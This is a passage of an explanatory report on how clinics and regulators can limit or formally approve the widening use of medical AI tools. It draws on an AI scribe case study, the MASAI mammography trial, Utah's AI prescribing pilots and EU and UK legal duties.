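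Training can teach staff what the permitted role is, which errors to expect and why fluent text may still be wrong. Organisations may be tempted to rely on it alone because it's cheap and quick to arrange, but it's a weak defence against habit and doesn't give doctors more time. All the doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had been through AI training, and those who saw only ChatGPT's recommendations still did worse than those who also saw the ratings. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, but it clearly left room for improvement.

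The table matches each measure to the kinds of widening it can stop.

| Countermeasure | What it can stop |
|---|---|
| Functions switched off, and new ones off by default | A new task |
| Limits on accounts and appointment types | New users, or a new group of patients |
| Review time in the timetable, with no extra patients until a test | Less human review |
| A judgement recorded before the output appears | More weight in the decision |
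| Longer review of risky and random cases | Less human review |
| Practice without the tool | More weight in the decision, if staff would otherwise lose the skill to disagree |
| A named owner and expiring permissions | Any widening that monitoring has brought to light |
| A ban on use in statutory decisions | A new task, or more weight in those decisions |
| Training | Widening through ignorance of the permitted role |

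## Deciding whether to reverse or approve a wider role

In November, Dr Hallam's monthly sample of the scribe's work includes a note that ends "Possible diagnosis: type 2 diabetes". The patient had said she was always thirsty, but neither she nor the doctor had mentioned diabetes. Dr Hallam searches the log and finds 180 notes with a line like this, all written since a software update three weeks earlier. Doctors signed 140 of them without removing the line.

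The managers now have to decide what to do about the diagnoses and about the letters, which doctors have been writing with the scribe since March.

### Four choices

| Choice | What the managers do | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Stop it at once | Switch the function off the same day, before they know how much harm it has done | Errors could hurt someone badly and would be easy to miss |
| Return to the permitted role | Set a date for ending the new use and arrange how staff will do the work instead | The use has little evidence behind it, but another week or two is unlikely to hurt anyone |
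| Allow it for a limited time | Set an expiry date, a closer check and a limit on who may use it | Errors would be minor or easy to catch, and stopping would cause real difficulty |
| Assess it and approve it | Test the use as if it were a new product, then rewrite the permitted role | The results meet a standard that the managers set before seeing them |

Managers can change their decision later. They might stop a use in November and approve it in March. Temporary permission is the easiest choice to misuse, because if nobody collects evidence while it lasts, the managers will know no more when it expires than when they granted it, and will probably extend it.

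The same choices apply when the role has widened because doctors read less. The managers can restore the full review, or approve a shorter one if they have evidence that it catches enough errors.

### Five criteria

**Severity of harm.** The managers should ask what harm the worst plausible error would do and whether anyone could correct it. A wrong clinical code might lead to an unnecessary check, while a wrong diagnosis could delay the right treatment for months, and other doctors may copy it from the record.

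**Evidence for the new use.** The scribe's good notes are little evidence that it will write good letters, because a letter leaves out more and goes to someone who wasn't in the room. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) addresses a similar problem, the lack of agreement on what makes an AI-drawn treatment plan "clinically acceptable". It describes three kinds of evidence: comparison with manual work, experts' ratings, and the effect on efficiency and patients. The clinic could compare the scribe's letters with ones that doctors wrote themselves, ask hospital specialists to rate both without knowing which are which, and count how many referrals come back with questions.

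One factor is whether anyone would notice an error. A specialist reading a referral letter may phone about a strange dose but won't know to ask about an allergy that the letter leaves out.

If each doctor sends four letters a day and each letter takes three minutes longer by hand, reversing the expansion adds 12 minutes of work to her day. Unless the managers remove an appointment, she will probably spend less time reviewing notes, so reversing one expansion could make another worse.

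Whether to approve a wider role depends partly on whether the people affected know about it. The clinic's patients agreed to be recorded so that the scribe could draft a note, but nobody asked them about its use for diagnoses.

The managers shouldn't score these criteria and add up the scores, because a large time saving could then outweigh a serious hidden risk. It is better to start with how much harm an error could do and whether anyone would notice it. If the harm could be serious and the error would probably go unnoticed, they should turn the function off however much time it saves. The other criteria can help managers choose between the remaining options.

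### Whether unplanned uses are worth keeping

Staff who use a tool every day often find out what it can do before their managers or even its manufacturer. A clinic that reversed every unplanned use would lose some good ideas, and its doctors would learn not to report new ones.

In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, Smith and Ives (2025) asked 42 people, including 19 patients and 13 health professionals, about possible rules for health professionals. One rule was that professionals should use an AI system only for the purpose it was designed for. Twenty-eight people called this essential, eight called it important, and one called it unimportant.

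Their written comments were more divided. Some thought the rule might stifle innovation, and one pointed out that doctors already prescribe diabetes drugs for weight loss. Others replied that the designed use is the one most likely to have been evaluated. Even those in favour of off-label use accepted that it was risky, and one suggested requiring ethical approval. The survey was a small pilot that recruited partly through social media, so the respondents' arguments are more useful than the percentages.

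The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks, because a tablet prescribed for a new purpose is still the same tablet, and earlier trials have recorded its side effects. A scribe's letter is a new kind of output, and the supplier can change how the scribe writes it with an overnight update. One respondent said that an AI system's performance shifts with its data and that professionals lack the tools to tell whether it is still safe.

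Eight months of sending letters without any trouble, which the clinic's doctors might cite, is weak evidence that the letters contain no serious errors. Suppose the doctors sent 900 letters in that time, 1 in 100 contained a serious error, and each error had a 10% chance of being noticed and reported. The chance of hearing about none of the nine errors would be 0.9⁹, or about 39%.

But the old letters are still useful, because somebody can check them. Dr Hallam could pick 100 at random and compare each with the signed note and any recording the clinic kept. At five minutes each, this would take just over eight hours. If she finds no serious errors, and would reliably have spotted any, the true rate of serious errors is probably below about 3%.

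### What carers think of a summary that nobody checks

Approving a shorter review also affects the people in the records. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,127 carers in England, of whom 1,102 passed an attention check. Each carer read about Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful during an hour-long assessment at home. In one version, the social worker types notes. In another, an AI tool summarises a recording, and the social worker checks and corrects the summary. In the third, she uses the summary without checking it.

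The carers then said how far they agreed with nine statements about the fairness of the process. The table shows the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed, for five of the statements.

| The process | Human notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 39 | 43 | −14 |
| Was transparent | 35 | 41 | −20 |
| Treated Alex as a person | 53 | 27 | −17 |
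| Respected Alex's privacy | 53 | 15 | −3 |
| Gave Alex enough control | 18 | 6 | −44 |

The checked summary did about as well as human notes on six of the nine statements, though not on privacy or on treating Alex as a person. When nobody checked the summary, ratings fell on every statement except the one about collecting only necessary information.

The experiment measured how fair the process seemed, not whether carers would accept the tool for themselves. The sample wasn't representative, and Alex was fictional. The experiment also compared a proper check with no check, so we don't know how carers would rate a five-second glance.

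Even so, a clinic that tells patients a doctor reads every note is promising something like the version the carers thought fair. If its doctors have stopped reading the notes, patients are unknowingly getting something closer to the unchecked version. Managers who approve a shorter review should therefore tell patients. In the survey by Smith and Ives, 32 of the 42 respondents thought it essential or important for patients to know when AI is used in their care. Some of the carers also wanted the person being assessed to see the summary and correct it, which could help with omissions, since Alex would know what he or she had said.

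### How Swedish researchers tested a smaller human role

Breast screening in Sweden shows how much evidence it can take to approve less human review. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists still read those that scored 10, but only one read the rest. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

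*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that the researchers first analysed safety in about 80,000 women and found no sign that detection had fallen. In the full group, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the reading work by 44%.

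Screening with AI found more cancers, but the single reader might still have missed dangerous ones. To check whether the AI was safe, the researchers counted interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

The researchers had decided in advance that the AI arrangement would pass if the results ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than usual. The estimated rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the arrangement passed fairly narrowly. The trial gives good evidence that the arrangement isn't much worse on this measure, but doesn't establish that it prevents interval cancers. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of the cancers present (80.5% compared with 73.8%) without more false alarms. None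 of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

The trial is now complete, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* says that many Swedish regions have begun using AI in this way. They will still need to watch for updates to the software, which was Transpara version 1.7 in the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. That is probably an improvement, but a hospital that installs version 2.1 is sorting mammograms differently from the trial.

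A clinic with twelve doctors can't run a trial of this size, but it can still use a comparison group and a limit set beforehand. If the managers want to let doctors skim short, routine notes, they could randomly assign half of those notes to be skimmed and the rest to be reviewed in full, then have somebody check a sample from each group against the recordings.

### Utah's staged approval of AI prescribing

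Utah has been reducing human review of prescription renewals in steps. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to suspend state rules while a company tests a product. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with the telehealth company Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions that a clinician has already issued. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the pilot covers 190 drugs and excludes injections, ADHD drugs and pain drugs. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the AI then renews prescriptions in that class without their review.

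If the doctors found no serious errors among 250 renewals, the state could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1.2%. A clinic that copied the idea should decide how many errors would keep the doctors reviewing, as well as how many cases to check.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 9%. So in about 6 or 7 of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed a drug when a doctor wanted to know more first. Some of the agreement may reflect automation bias, since the doctors were judging the AI's recommendation from information the AI had gathered.

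The state made a deliberate decision, but it left out people with good reason to be involved. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in an April letter that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The state replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation and that the AI could not start new prescriptions or change a patient's treatment.

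By November, Utah had dropped two drugs from the pilot but kept it going, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports. The agreement with the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) lasts 12 months, so it should come up for renewal around January 2027.

Utah has approved three more pilots. In one, which began on 5 October, an AI system from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. For the first 100 patients, a doctor reviews each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the prescriptions weekly, after they have gone out. From then on, a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. If 20 of 1,000 prescriptions in a month were wrong, a 10% check would catch about two, perhaps weeks late. That may be acceptable for an acne cream, but it would be reckless for a blood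 thinner.

Utah seems to have learned from the first pilot. Nolla met the licensing board before getting approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The other two pilots, for repeat prescriptions and pelvic floor therapy, need regulators' written approval before they reduce human oversight. This is safer than reducing oversight automatically after a fixed number of cases, because someone has to look at the results and agree. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that outside evaluators will also help with oversight.

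In a commentary on the Doctronic pilot, Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warned of scope creep, in which suppliers may change a tool significantly after adoption without the scrutiny it got at the start. Nolla's pilot differs from scope creep in this sense because the state approved it separately. However, the state had reassured the board in April that Doctronic's AI couldn't start new prescriptions, and six months later the state allowed another company's AI to do so. One approval can make the next seem like a small step, even when someone signs off on each.

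### Plans made before a product changes

A medical device manufacturer can sometimes get permission for changes in advance. Under the FDA's guidance, a predetermined change control plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make to a device, how it will test and release them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

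These plans are useful for updates but of little help with a wider purpose, because the changes have to keep the device within its intended use. A manufacturer could use one to retrain a breast-screening system on images from new mammography machines, but not to make it diagnose lung disease.

The clinic could still use the idea. In January the managers might have written that the scribe could start drafting letters once two doctors had checked 100 test letters and found no more than one serious error. The doctor who found the letter function in March would then have had a way to get it approved.

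### Legal duties after a change of purpose

Approving a new use can change who is legally responsible for it. Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a deployer takes on the provider's duties in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

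A clinic in the EU that approved an administrative scribe for diagnosis would risk the last of these. It would then have to manage the system's risks, keep technical documentation and get the system through a conformity assessment, which few clinics could do. The original provider would have to cooperate, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

Informal use is harder to classify, because Article 25 doesn't specify how many doctors must act on a scribe's diagnoses before the clinic has changed the scribe's intended purpose. A written approval would be much clearer evidence of a change than a habit would be. This could tempt managers to ignore the habit, but if a patient came to harm, they would still have to explain why they had.

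The EU has postponed these duties through the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists by field, such as employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Medical device law applies in the meantime.

In Britain, a manufacturer that adds diagnosis to the scribe's purpose has to meet the medical device regulations for that use. If doctors use the scribe for diagnosis but the manufacturer hasn't added that purpose, the clinic is responsible for the off-label use. In either case, an NHS clinic should reassess its own safety case under DCB0160, because a list of hazards for note-taking won't cover a wrong diagnosis.

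Utah's pilots avoid some of these problems only because the state agreed not to enforce its own rules, a waiver that a clinic can't give itself. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) adds that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

### The clinic's decision

When Dr Hallam asks the scribe's supplier about the diagnoses, it says the October update added a feature called "clinical insights", which was on by default. The supplier has not registered the scribe as a medical device.

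One of the doctors, Dr Osei, wants to keep the feature. It suggested coeliac disease for a patient with long-standing tiredness, she ordered a test, and the result was positive. She might have missed the diagnosis without the scribe. But nobody has checked the other 179 suggestions, and some may have misled doctors.

Research doesn't settle the matter either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A model that diagnoses well on its own therefore doesn't always make doctors better at diagnosis. The trial by Everett and colleagues found a clear improvement when doctors used a system designed to work alongside them. Neither trial tested a scribe that puts a diagnosis into a note just before a doctor signs it.

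The managers decide to stop the feature at once. An error could be serious, and the doctors had left in 140 of the 180 lines and nobody had raised the matter. Stopping causes little disruption, since the doctors diagnosed patients without the feature until October.

Switching it off doesn't remove the diagnoses from the patients' records, so each doctor has to review her own notes. At five minutes each, the 140 notes will take about 12 hours, or an hour per doctor. The doctors should correct the notes with dated amendments instead of deleting the lines, so that anyone who later investigates a patient's care can see what the doctor saw.

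The managers also say what would make them reconsider. Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, propose approving clinical AI in phases, each with acceptance criteria set beforehand, named owners and a way to go back. In the "silent" phase, the system runs without changing anyone's care, and the organisation records how often its output differs from clinicians' judgments. Success in that phase doesn't by itself justify using the system in care. The proposal as a whole is untested, but Penda's shadow mode shows that a clinic can run a tool silently.

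| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| **Decision** | Stop at once. The supplier switched off "clinical insights" for every user on 12 November. |
| **Made by** | The clinic's managers, after a report from Dr Hallam. |
| **What happened** | From 21 October the scribe added possible diagnoses that nobody had mentioned. It did so in 180 drafts, and doctors signed 140 of them with the line still in. |
| **Severity** | High. A wrong diagnosis could delay treatment, and other doctors could copy it. |
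| **Evidence** | One suggestion led to a correct diagnosis. Nobody has checked the others. |
| **Would anyone notice an error?** | Probably not. No doctor reported the new lines. |
| **Cost of stopping** | Low. Some patients may lose a useful suggestion. |
| **What patients knew** | They had agreed to a recording for a note of the consultation. Nobody told them about diagnoses. |
| **Legal position** | The supplier has not registered the scribe as a medical device. Dr Hallam reported the feature to the MHRA on 13 November. |
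| **Corrections** | By 26 November each doctor checks her affected notes, amends them, and contacts any patient whose care the suggestion may have changed. |
| **Disagreement** | Dr Osei would have kept the feature for a month with a second doctor checking each suggestion. |
| **What would reopen the decision** | A version registered for this purpose, followed by a silent test on at least 300 consultations. The managers will set the pass mark before the test starts. |
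| **Follow-up** | Dr Hallam searches the log for new diagnoses on 19 November and 10 December. |

The record includes Dr Osei's view because she may turn out to be right, and because other doctors will be more willing to report an unplanned use if they see that the managers took her argument seriously.

The managers decide separately to allow letters until 31 January, for doctors only, provided the doctor who saw the patient reads each letter against the signed note before sending it. Dr Hallam will check 100 of the old letters by the middle of December. If more than one contains a serious error, the managers will stop the letters then and take one appointment a day out of each doctor's timetable so the doctors have time to write them themselves.
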